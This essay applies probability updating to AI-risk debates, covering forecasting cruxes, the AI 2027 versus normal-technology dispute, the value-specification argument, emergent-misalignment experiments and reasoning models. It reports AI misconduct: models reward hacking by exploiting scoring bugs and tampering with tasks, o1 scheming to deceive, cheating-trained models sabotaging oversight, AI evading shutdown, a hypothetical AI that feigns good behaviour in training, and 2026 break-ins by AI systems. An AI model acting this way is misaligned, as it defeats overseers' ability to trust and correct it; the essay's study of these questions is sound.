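Here H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. In one example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. That would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and otherwise it would fall to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, her uncertainty is 0.217 now and would average 0.213 once she learned the answer, a reduction of about 2%. This was a high score for the project.

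The table gives the percentage of uncertainty that some of the questions would remove for the median member of each group:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Testers find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
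| The median superforecaster gives at least 5% to extinction from AI | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure of a technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The best question for each group was whether the people it already trusted would change their minds. This makes some sense, because experts who changed their minds would probably have seen new evidence, but the question doesn't identify what that evidence would be.

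Apart from opinions, the concerned group cared most about alignment, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI seeking power. Several popular topics, including faster economic growth and compulsory testing of AI systems, had no value to the median member of either group. Many participants thought growth had little to do with the risk, and 4% growth wasn't unusual by past standards. An example in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* files describes a forecaster whose estimate wouldn't change even after a deadly cyberattack.

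A question about very diagnostic evidence can still score badly if people don't expect to see that evidence. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 13. But the median sceptic gave this only a 0.25% chance. A similar limit applies to all the sceptics' forecasts, because a person's current credence should equal the average credence they expect to have later. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to reaching 1%.

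### How little the answers would settle

The question most likely to bring the two groups together was the one about replication and shutdown. It asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, or a similar body would find these abilities by the end of 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic and a concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

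| | Chance of the finding | Catastrophe now | If testers find it | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

They are 22.7 percentage points apart. A positive finding would widen the gap to about 30 points, since both would become more worried but Yael by far more. Without one, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. The researchers combined the two forecasts of the finding into a single probability of 22% and reported an expected gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of about 5%. (Weighting the two gaps directly gives 21.7 points. The reported figure seems to come from a score on a logarithmic scale.)

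Even this small convergence depends on the combined probability. By Yael's figures, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because she expects Blake's credence to hardly move and her own to average 22.9% after the answer, which is its current value, as coherence requires. By Blake's figures, the expected gap is 20.9 points, because he thinks the finding is unlikely and that its absence will reassure her. So two coherent people searching for cruxes can't expect the same convergence unless they agree on how likely the evidence is.

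An outsider might learn more from the answer than either group would. The median concerned participant gave the METR finding a 25% chance and the median sceptic gave it 1%, so a positive result would be 25 times as probable on the concerned group's view as on the sceptics'. After such a result, someone who began undecided between the groups would give nearly all their credence to the concerned group, and their own probability of catastrophe would roughly double, from about 12% to 24%. They should hesitate to update that far, because a group could be right about AI's abilities in 2030 and wrong about whether those abilities lead to catastrophe by 2100.

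Two months of argument changed the participants' estimates very little. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public starting to take notice of AI, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the estimates changed so little, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

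Scholars who have taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects report more change in beliefs, though still not much. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), about 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers. These scholars usually had experimental results to argue over, while the AI participants were asking about events that mostly hadn't happened yet.

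### Models too vague to test

Some of the low scores came from the questions' wording. One participant objected that a forecast about AI demonstrating power-seeking depended so much on who was judging that it was "essentially meaningless". A sceptic pointed out that the answer to the METR question could be yes even if AI barely had the three abilities. The researchers also suspect that people imagine different events when they read the same question. If it asks whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture the AI defying a government, while a sceptic may picture something that only technically meets the criteria.

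Some of the concerned participants said the METR finding would make them more worried because dangerous AI would be closer. Others said it would make them less worried because it would mean the testers were good enough to catch the problem in time. Both replies are reasonable, but a person who hasn't chosen between them beforehand can later use either to defend the view they already had.

A broad view of AI often doesn't imply a definite probability for what a particular system will do next year. Deriving one takes extra assumptions, and the prediction is only as secure as they are. Neuroscientists have met the same difficulty in an adversarial collaboration on consciousness. According to *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, theories that an experiment doesn't directly test may need extra hypotheses to yield a prediction, and their supporters then have little confidence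 in it. Insisting on a test where every theory makes a prediction can also lead researchers to study something peripheral. Questions about 2030 may be peripheral in this way to a dispute about 2100.

When people have to state probabilities, a view vague enough to fit either outcome can still lose credence to one that made the observed outcome more probable. Suppose a pessimist thinks that dangerous AI might misbehave openly or might hide its intentions, and so gives the next system a 50% chance of behaving well. An optimist gives it 90%. If the system behaves well, that is compatible with the pessimist's view but was more probable on the optimist's, so someone who began with even odds should lower their credence in pessimism to 36%.

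Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worried researcher say in 2018, "I will accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort." This contradicts the rule that a person's current credence should equal their expected future credence. If a person puts the risk at 30%, and a warning sign with a 10% chance of appearing would raise that to 60%, then they must drop to about 27% if the sign doesn't appear. The drop is small because they didn't expect the sign, but it can't be zero. People who cite a development as evidence for their view after it happens should likewise be able to say what probability they gave it before, and how much they would have conceded if it hadn't happened.

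### AI 2027 and AI as normal technology

Two well-known accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI begins to automate AI research and progress accelerates sharply. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did. Later that year, both groups wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out what they agree on. Those points of agreement are a good guide to which developments won't settle the dispute.

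Both sides expect AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) by about 2028, and both can accept that it may still fail at routine tasks through 2029. A record score or a blunder is therefore weak evidence for either account, though people regularly cite both. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that evaluating a model doesn't establish whether products built on it are useful. He would expect scores to improve even if businesses took decades to make full use of AI.

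Disappointing models aren't much evidence for the view that AI is a normal technology. Some people moved towards that view after GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, fell short of their hopes. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns that such people may have misunderstood the view. It is mainly about how slowly people and institutions adopt new technology, so it doesn't require any particular model to be weak.

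The two accounts make different predictions about what happens after AI becomes very capable. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. The central disagreement is whether AI will start to improve itself in a rapid loop, which the project expects within two to ten years. Both sides agree that the normal-technology view will have failed if companies build and deploy AI with fully general human-level abilities within a decade.

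Suppose a reader thinks the two accounts are equally likely, and gives the loop a 40% chance of starting by 2030 if the first is true and 4% if the second is. If the loop starts by then, the odds on the first account should rise tenfold. If it doesn't, the reader's credence in that account should fall only from 50% to 38%, because even on the first account the loop would probably start later. Its absence by 2035 would be much stronger evidence. The most diagnostic observations may therefore come late, and one of them, the start of the loop, would leave little time to act.

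Earlier tests are possible, but they are harder to define. According to a commenter on the forum thread *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan told an interviewer that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This test has a date, but it would be better if he and his critics had agreed beforehand on a list of errands and an acceptable failure rate.

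Even a clear result on the speed of AI progress wouldn't show how hard alignment is. Kapoor and colleagues agree that alignment is unsolved, and the loop could start whether it is hard or easy. A reader who saw the loop begin should shorten their timeline a great deal, but they would need to see how the systems in the loop behaved before changing their view of alignment.

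## Language models' grasp of human values as evidence in both directions

Large language models answer everyday moral and practical questions much as people would. If someone asks GPT-4 how to get a woman in labour to hospital when the car has a flat tyre, it will suggest something sensible, such as calling an ambulance. OpenAI trained it to predict text that people had written, and then trained it further on people's ratings of its answers, without giving it a written definition of human values. Some people think this is good news about alignment, while others think it adds little to what we already knew.

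### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger of MIRI should now consider alignment easier than they once did. He attributed two separate worries to them. One was about specifying human values, which means producing a function that rates how good or bad any outcome is, accurately enough for a machine to pursue that function safely. The other was about getting a machine to pursue the function once someone had it.

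According to Barnett, MIRI expected specification to be hard mainly because human values are complex. But GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, at least in text, and it usually does what people mean instead of what they literally say. So specification, one of the two problems, was turning out to be easier than MIRI had suggested.

Barnett thought that specifying human values required more than understanding them, because a system that understood them might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 gives its judgements when asked, so developers could in principle use a later model's judgements to set another system's goals. Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand people, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that alignment is easy.

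His evidence came from ordinary use of GPT-4, without a controlled comparison with people's answers. His critics mostly accepted the evidence but disputed what followed from it.

### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict which answers people would approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting anything in particular into an AI's preferences. He compared an AI's knowledge of human values to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which help a little but don't solve the main problem.

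Bensinger asked what GPT-4 added, since an AI could already learn what is good by phoning a person, and nobody thinks telephones solve part of alignment. Other commenters answered that the person would be slower than the AI and wouldn't know the context of its decision, whereas a language model inside the AI could follow its reasoning and judge every step. Their answer weakens Bensinger's analogy, but it assumes that the rest of the system would act on the language model's judgements.

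Those judgements may also be less reliable than they look. GPT-4 learned to give answers that people approve of, which are usually but not always right. A powerful system searching for plans that GPT-4 would rate highly might find one that gets a high rating despite being terrible.

One reply on MIRI's side explained why it should be harder to train an AI to care about human values than to know what they are. Reality "bites back" against false beliefs: an AI that reasons badly about chemistry will make wrong predictions, probably in other subjects too. But an AI can predict chemical reactions accurately without caring about people at all. A critic objected that developers can penalise bad conduct directly, so training bites back against bad preferences too.

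The reply to this was an example in which developers want an AI to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe, but it ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi. If it also believes that making diamonds for now will help it calculate pi later, it will behave during training exactly as the developers hoped, and no reward or penalty will correct its goal. The example shows that an AI can behave well in training while having the wrong goal. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how often training would produce such an AI, which the example doesn't show.

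### What the older texts support

People often cite Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) as a failed prediction that AI would lack common sense. In the essay, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building has a device that can make any specified outcome happen. They ask it to move her as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Adding exceptions to the wish doesn't help, because there are always more ways for it to go wrong. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality.

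The text doesn't support the charge, because the device isn't intelligent and can't take instructions in English. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note explaining that the essay is about how much information human values contain, and therefore how much has to get into a superintelligence's goals. Language models might help with that, though. One commenter on Barnett's post suggested that developers could now replace a very long description of human values with a short instruction to ask GPT what is good.

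Both sides quote a 2016 paper by Soares on value learning. Barnett cites its statement that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Soares cites the warning in its abstract that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act on them. Bensinger adds that the sentence Barnett quotes is about finding the part of an AI's internal model that represents human preferences and connecting it to the AI's goals in a way that still holds as the model changes, and asking a chatbot a question does neither of these things.

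MIRI made a similar distinction in its 2017 research agenda. It thought it implausible that anyone could write out people's intentions in full for a machine, but suggested that an AI might learn them from examples, as image classifiers learn to recognise cats. It also warned that an AI might work out the intended goals and still not pursue them, just as people know what natural selection "intended" sex for and still use contraceptives.

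Barnett's best evidence is an Arbital article that he assumes Yudkowsky wrote. It describes a hypothetical function that takes a complete physical description of a universe and returns that universe's true value, and says that for a superintelligence, such a function "probably solves the whole problem". So MIRI did sometimes treat specification as central. But GPT-4 is some way from being that function, since it evaluates short written descriptions of mostly familiar situations.

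Bensinger conceded that MIRI had used "value specification" since 2014 to name a smallish but nontrivial part of the problem. Barnett also quotes him as admitting that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become this good with language before it matched people in general scientific ability. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a commenter's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence.

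MIRI therefore distinguished between knowing human values and caring about them before GPT-4 appeared. But Barnett is right that its writers also thought specification would be difficult and didn't expect this much help with it so early. They should now think alignment is easier than they did before, though only slightly if specification was always a small part of what worried them.

### Three claims and one model

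GPT-4's behaviour bears on at least three claims:

- V: computers can learn human values from text well before they reach human-level ability.
- G: with ordinary training, an advanced AI's goals will follow what it knows about human values.
- N: human-level AI arrives within 20 years.

Suppose Owen considers these claims independent, both before and after he tries GPT-4. He bases his likelihood ratio for V on the quality of its moral answers, for G on how well it follows instructions, and for N on the range of things it can do. The numbers are illustrative:

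| Claim | Before | Likelihood ratio | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.40 to 0.60, say 0.50 | 9 | 0.90 |
| G | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| N | 0.40 | 3 | 0.67 |

Owen can't pin down his starting figure for V, so he uses the middle of his range. He thinks a catastrophe is less likely if V and G are both true, because developers could then give an AI good goals fairly easily, and more likely if AI arrives early:

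| Probability of catastrophe | V and G both true | At least one false |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI within 20 years | 4% | 20% |
| Human-level AI later | 2% | 8% |

His credence that V and G are both true rises from 0.20 to 0.45. This lowers his risk given an early arrival from 16.8% to 12.8%, and given a later one from 6.8% to 5.3%. But he also thinks an early arrival is more likely than he did:

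before GPT-4: 0.40 × 16.8% + 0.60 × 6.8% = 10.8%

after GPT-4: 0.67 × 12.8% + 0.33 × 5.3% = 10.3%

Owen is now much more hopeful about alignment and has a much shorter timeline, but his catastrophe probability has hardly changed. Whether it rises or falls depends on his ratio for G. If he decides that good behaviour from a weak system is no evidence about the goals of a powerful one, the ratio is 1 and that probability rises to 11.4%. With a ratio of 3, it falls to 8.4%.

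Someone closer to MIRI's position might have given V a credence of 0.95 all along. If they share Owen's other starting figures and use a ratio of 1 for G, their catastrophe probability rises from 9% to 11%. GPT-4's grasp of values barely surprised them, so they mainly learned that AI might arrive sooner.

One forecaster described a real change of this kind in a similar debate. He thought it fortunate that AI had acquired general knowledge before it became good at pursuing long-term goals, since this gave researchers more time and better tools for alignment. But he had also shortened his timeline and become more pessimistic about whether companies and governments would coordinate, and his p(doom) was still above 50%.

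Another reply to Barnett, apparently by Yudkowsky, calls the success of deep learning a huge update against alignment, because nobody can see how such systems reach their answers. It calls the central role of language models a small update in favour, because developers might get an AI to do its thinking in readable sentences. Both points are reasonable, but anyone who had already become more pessimistic because deep learning is opaque shouldn't count GPT-4's opacity as a further reason for pessimism.

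### When training changes conduct

We can't tell from GPT-4's good answers whether its knowledge of values controls its conduct, because the two usually agree. Experiments that make the two differ are more informative. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result the researchers called emergent misalignment.

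In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in other subject areas. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. They trained copies of GPT-4o on this data and tested each copy with 44 prompts, counting an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on incorrect answers in any of the areas made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers didn't. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

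The same thing happened when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a model for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it conveys far less information than a worked example. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains some representation of it. They found internal features that seemed to correspond to villainous characters. Strengthening one of these, which they called a toxic persona, made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

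Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied a single 14-billion-parameter model, which gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time after training on bad advice. Blocking a set of persona-related directions in the model's internal activity throughout training reduced the rate to 0.0%, while blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to a model that had received no bad training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, blocking these directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the method didn't separate that behaviour from the wider misalignment.

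Pessimists can point out that a few thousand examples were enough to change the model's behavior, although it presumably still knew that robbing banks is wrong. Optimists can point out that in Wang and colleagues' experiments, about 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. If so little training can select a whole character, developers may be able to select a good one. Both groups can be right, because the results make it more likely that developers can align a model like GPT-4o but less likely that the model will stay aligned through further training.

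The pessimists' point depends on the model keeping its knowledge through the training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that bad training may also damage a model's ability to represent different characters and keep them distinct. If so, some of the misconduct may come from lost ability, which would make it weaker evidence that a system can know what is right and pursue something else.

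It is also unclear how often this would happen by accident. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced the relevant features in four models to web documents about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62% of answers misaligned. Fine-tuning on the human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had generated from the same material did.

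In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) did produce broad misalignment by training on human writing, in this case answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The format may explain the difference, since this data was already in question-and-answer form. The least popular answers had a larger effect, but the most popular ones also caused some misalignment. Good chemistry answers are unlikely to teach a model to behave badly, so part of the effect may be that new training erodes earlier safety training.

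Wang and colleagues also tested models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. These models were more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though they didn't become broadly malicious. Deception and sabotage may matter more for loss of control than advice to rob a bank does.

These findings support the point Bentham's Bulldog made in 2025 that reinforcement learning can shape an AI's drives. But the resulting drives went well beyond the wrong answers that the researchers had rewarded.

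Optimists expect advanced AI to care only about what training has shaped it to care about, so they think a programming agent would write software in the usual ways and never consider seizing power. Pessimists expect a sufficiently capable agent to look for whatever would make the software most likely to get written, and to find that seizing power would help. Fine-tuning a chatbot on bad advice doesn't test which view is right.

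### What each side would have predicted

Each side accuses the other of deciding what the evidence means after seeing it. Nobody recorded probabilities beforehand, but the older texts and the logic of each position suggest roughly what each would have expected:

| Result | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges everyday moral questions well before reaching human level | Likely | Less likely |
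| Weak AI usually does what people intend | Likely | Likely |
| Narrow bad training causes broad misconduct | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| A little good training reverses it | Fairly likely | No clear prediction |
| More capable agents break rules they understand | Unlikely | Likely |

There is good evidence that pessimists expected weak AI to behave well. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a long period in which smarter AI is safer, followed by a sudden reversal once it becomes powerful. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky imagined programmers growing excited as their AI got more and more moral problems right, shortly before it became dangerous. Optimists object that today's models show no sign that their good behavior is part of a plan to seize power later. But Bostrom also allowed for an AI that sincerely tries to please people until it discovers a harmful way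 of doing so.

Even so, GPT-4's good behaviour should make pessimists slightly less pessimistic because, as one commenter on Barnett's post argued, they would have taken a lack of moral common sense as bad news. The update could be tiny. Suppose a pessimist is 80% confident that alignment is hard, and thinks GPT-4 had a 90% chance of behaving well if it is hard and a 95% chance if it is easy. Their confidence that it is hard should then fall only to about 79%.

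Optimists have a similar problem with emergent misalignment, which its discoverers and OpenAI's researchers both studied because it was unexpected. Someone who now says its easy reversal confirms their view should also say whether they had expected, based on that view, that training a model on insecure code would produce a malicious chatbot.

A few people did name tests in advance. One of Barnett's critics said he would update if developers could, without separate filters, make language models that users couldn't trick into breaking their rules. Soares doubted that a model trained only on pre-1990 material could work out for itself why people would need an indirect way to tell a superintelligence what to value, though he thought this was only loosely related to the ability that mattered. An optimist in a related debate predicted that models would become much better at pursuing goals over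 the next few years while remaining about as easy to correct.

The 2026 break-ins by AI systems that admitted such actions were wrong are evidence against that last prediction. Newer models may not have worse goals than GPT-4, since GPT-4 could hardly have carried out such a break-in whatever its goals. If GPT-4 behaved well partly because it couldn't do much else, its good behaviour was weaker evidence for G than it seemed in 2023, and Owen should move his ratio of 1.5 closer to 1.

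## Reasoning models as evidence on timelines and on alignment

Between GPT-4 and the agents behind the 2026 break-ins, developers found a new way to train language models. They gave a model problems whose answers a computer could check, let it write out its working at length, and rewarded it when the final answer was right. OpenAI announced two of these "reasoning models", o1 and o3, in September and December 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025.

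Many forecasters shortened their timelines after seeing reasoning models, while safety researchers disagreed about whether these models made alignment easier or harder. The models provided several pieces of evidence at once, and later findings have cast doubt on some of them but not all.

### What the developers did

DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An early version called R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded each answer for being correct and for keeping the working separate from the conclusion, then compared its reward with those of the other answers:

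advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A single success therefore changes the model more than a single failure. R1-Zero had no examples of good reasoning to copy. During training, its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

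R1-Zero's score on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74% on the same exam and GPT-4o averaged 12%.

Tests like this soon stopped being useful for comparing the best models. *Teaching AI to reason* reports that models had saturated most mathematics benchmarks, so the research group Epoch AI built a much harder one called FrontierMath. Earlier models, including o1, could solve hardly any of its problems, but OpenAI claimed that o3 could solve 25%. The same thing happened with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* gives only modest scores for o1. In January 2025, Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reported in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* that o3 had scored 88%, compared with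 75% for an average online worker.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin calls this ambiguous evidence about timelines because he already expected AI to be very good at mathematics.

### Four observations

Training on checkable tasks made models much more capable. This is a reason to expect a shorter timeline, though its strength depends on whether the skills carry over to messier work, such as organising an event. It is also mildly bad news about alignment, because the new training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward, whereas GPT-4 learned mainly by imitating human writing.

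Models also did better when they used more computation while answering. On AIME, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. This favours a shorter timeline if the extra computation is affordable. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, distinguishes computation used for training, which a developer pays for once, from computation used on a task, which the developer pays for every time someone asks a question. Neither cost is much direct evidence about how hard alignment is.

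The models wrote their reasoning in text that people could mostly read. This is good news about alignment, because developers can look in it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It gives no reason to change estimates of when human-level AI will arrive.

Finally, the models learned to exploit flaws in their scoring. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models getting impossibly high scores by using bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the task. When METR's researchers asked about such strategies, the models disavowed them and seemed to know that users didn't want them. This makes alignment look harder, since understanding what users wanted didn't stop the models from cheating. It might also lengthen timeline estimates slightly, because training models to maximize a score is harder to extend to tasks where nobody can write a reliable scoring rule.

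Suppose Mira gives 40% to human-level AI arriving by 2035. She gives 50% to alignment being tractable, meaning that researchers will be able to align the first human-level systems in time. For simplicity, she treats the two claims as independent and ignores the possible effect of cheating on her timeline. Her likelihood ratios are illustrative, and each one assumes that she already knows the observations above it:

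| Observation | AI by 2035 | Alignment tractable |
|---|---|---|
| Training on checkable tasks raised capability | 2 | 0.75 |
| More computation at answer time helped | 1.5 | 1 |
| The reasoning was readable | 1 | 2 |
| Models exploited flaws in their scoring | 1 | 0.67 |
| All four together | 3 | 1 |

Her credence in an early arrival rises to 67%, but her credence that alignment is tractable ends where it started, at 50%. Three of the four observations affected her belief about alignment, but their effects cancelled out. Comparing only her starting and final credences would therefore not show that she had gained evidence about alignment from reasoning models.

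### Readable compared with what?

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, would object to the 2 that Mira gives readable reasoning. He argues in *o1 is a bad idea* that when a user asks GPT-4 to reason step by step, the text is roughly how the model reaches its answer. The training behind o1 rewards any text that leads to better answers, even if the words stop meaning what they normally mean, so o1 could in principle develop a private language. Demski also thinks that relying on reinforcement learning brings back the old problem of having to specify human values exactly right to avoid catastrophe. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* makes a similar complaint, and its author had hoped that AI companies would keep to pure language modelling.

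Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) put more trust in the reasoning models' text in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper endorsed by Hinton, with authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, as well as Bengio. They point out that when an ordinary chatbot reasons aloud, its reasoning is part of its output, which earlier training has pushed to look helpful and harmless. A reasoning model's reward depends on its final answer, so its working can reveal intentions that its answer would hide, and researchers have found models writing "Let's hack" before doing so.

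These arguments describe different ways text can mislead. Demski worries that the words will lose their ordinary meaning, while Korbak and colleagues worry about pressure to make them look good. R1-Zero gives Demski's worry some support, since it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one piece of reasoning. DeepSeek fixed this in R1 partly by adding a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced the model's performance.

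The two sides also compare reasoning models with different alternatives. One commenter on Demski's post ranked four kinds of AI from safest to least safe:

1. language models with only a little reinforcement learning
2. reasoning models whose developers take steps to keep the text faithful to the underlying reasoning
3. reasoning models without such steps
4. models that reason without words

The commenter expected their capabilities to run in the opposite order. o1 should have disappointed anyone who had expected human-level AI to be of the first kind and relieved anyone who had expected the fourth. Mira's ratio of 2 makes sense only if she had thought opaque reasoning was a serious possibility.

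In another exchange under the post, Demski remarked that people could see o1 "actively scheming to deceive", and someone asked whether that was a reason for optimism. It is bad news that o1 schemed but good news that people could see it, and these two observations are easy to mistake for one.

OpenAI also reported that after it taught o1-preview, an early version of o1, to reason about its safety rules, the model responded safely to 93% of a set of difficult harmful requests, including attempts to trick it. GPT-4o responded safely to 71%. The result still fell short for one of Barnett's critics, whose test was a model that users couldn't trick at all.

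### How forecasters and safety researchers updated

Kidd treated the two questions separately. He thought timelines were largely unchanged, or perhaps a year shorter. He cited forecasts that had moved by about a year after o3, with Metaculus moving to mid-2031 and the prediction market Manifold moving from 2030 to 2029. He suggested that forecasters may already have expected something like o3, since the underlying technique wasn't new.

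He had separate reasons for thinking the models were weakly good news for safety. Readable reasoning would help people supervise AI, and expensive answers would make it harder to run a huge number of copies at once. He made this judgment on the condition that the effect on timelines was negligible, so a reader can accept it without accepting his forecast, or accept the forecast without accepting the judgment.

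Other people changed their timelines by more, and then changed them back. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recalls the excitement early that year, when Sam Altman declared that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. He then gives several reasons why the mood turned:

- Skill at mathematics and programming didn't carry over to tasks like booking a flight as well as people had hoped. A senior employee at one AI company told Wiblin that this had ruled out a plausible route to very rapid progress.
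- More than two-thirds of the improvement seemed to come from giving models longer to think, which would be too expensive to repeat on the same scale.
- The training itself was inefficient. A model might reason for hundreds of pages and then learn only whether its answer was right.

Over 2025 the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033.

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), gives a similar reason for changing his own timeline. He had seen reasonably compelling arguments that much more reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress in 2025. Progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate, so he judged AGI before 2029 substantially less likely than he had before.

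None of these reasons concerns whether people can read a model's reasoning or whether the model cheats. Someone who became more optimistic about alignment because models' reasoning was readable had no reason to give up that optimism when timelines lengthened in 2025.

### When an observation no longer holds

If an observation turns out to be mistaken, or no longer supports what it seemed to support, only the beliefs that rested on it should move back. To undo an update, divide the odds by the likelihood ratio that the observation contributed:

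odds without the observation = current odds / likelihood ratio

For example, if Mira decided that the gains from longer answers were an illusion, she would divide her odds on an early arrival by 1.5, which would lower her credence in it from 67% to 57%. Her credence that alignment is tractable would stay at 50%.

Kidd made a correction of this kind. He had assumed that reinforcement learning on written reasoning would mostly reward good steps, which he thought safer than rewarding good results. After a comment from Kokotajlo, he added a note to his post saying that he no longer believed this and that more such training would be bad news for safety. He rightly left his timeline unchanged, but he also kept his overall verdict of "weakly positive", even though one of the reasons for it now counted against it. His other reasons might still support the verdict, but the case for it was weaker.

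In January 2026 Wiblin treated the cost of longer thinking as a reason to expect slower progress. By July he had seen a Redwood Research analysis which found that as AI systems took on longer tasks, their cost had stayed at about 3% of what a person would charge. He partly withdrew his argument and counted the change as one of five reasons for a shorter timeline, but warned that the finding came from only one analysis of one benchmark.

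The same correction should change more than Kidd's timeline, because his case for safety also rested partly on the high cost of running AI. He had considered a scenario in which the first company to build human-level AI runs several hundred million copies of it, which together overpower humanity. This seemed much less plausible to him because o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle. If AI labour costs a small fraction of what human labour does, he has less reason to doubt that scenario.

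The writer Gwern had raised a related objection under Kidd's post in January 2025. He argued that a developer could take successful answers that one model needed a lot of compute to produce and train the next model on them, which would then reach them with less compute.

### Applying the test to readable reasoning

Korbak and colleagues call readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. On hard enough tasks, they argue, current models need to write down intermediate results to reach the answer. On easier tasks models often write out their reasoning anyway, but that tendency could disappear. They also think further training might make the text drift from ordinary English, and that developers might make it unreliable by training it to look harmless. Even readable text can omit the incriminating part of a model's reasoning, so harmless-looking text isn't strong evidence that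 a model is safe.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although it did better on alignment evaluations.

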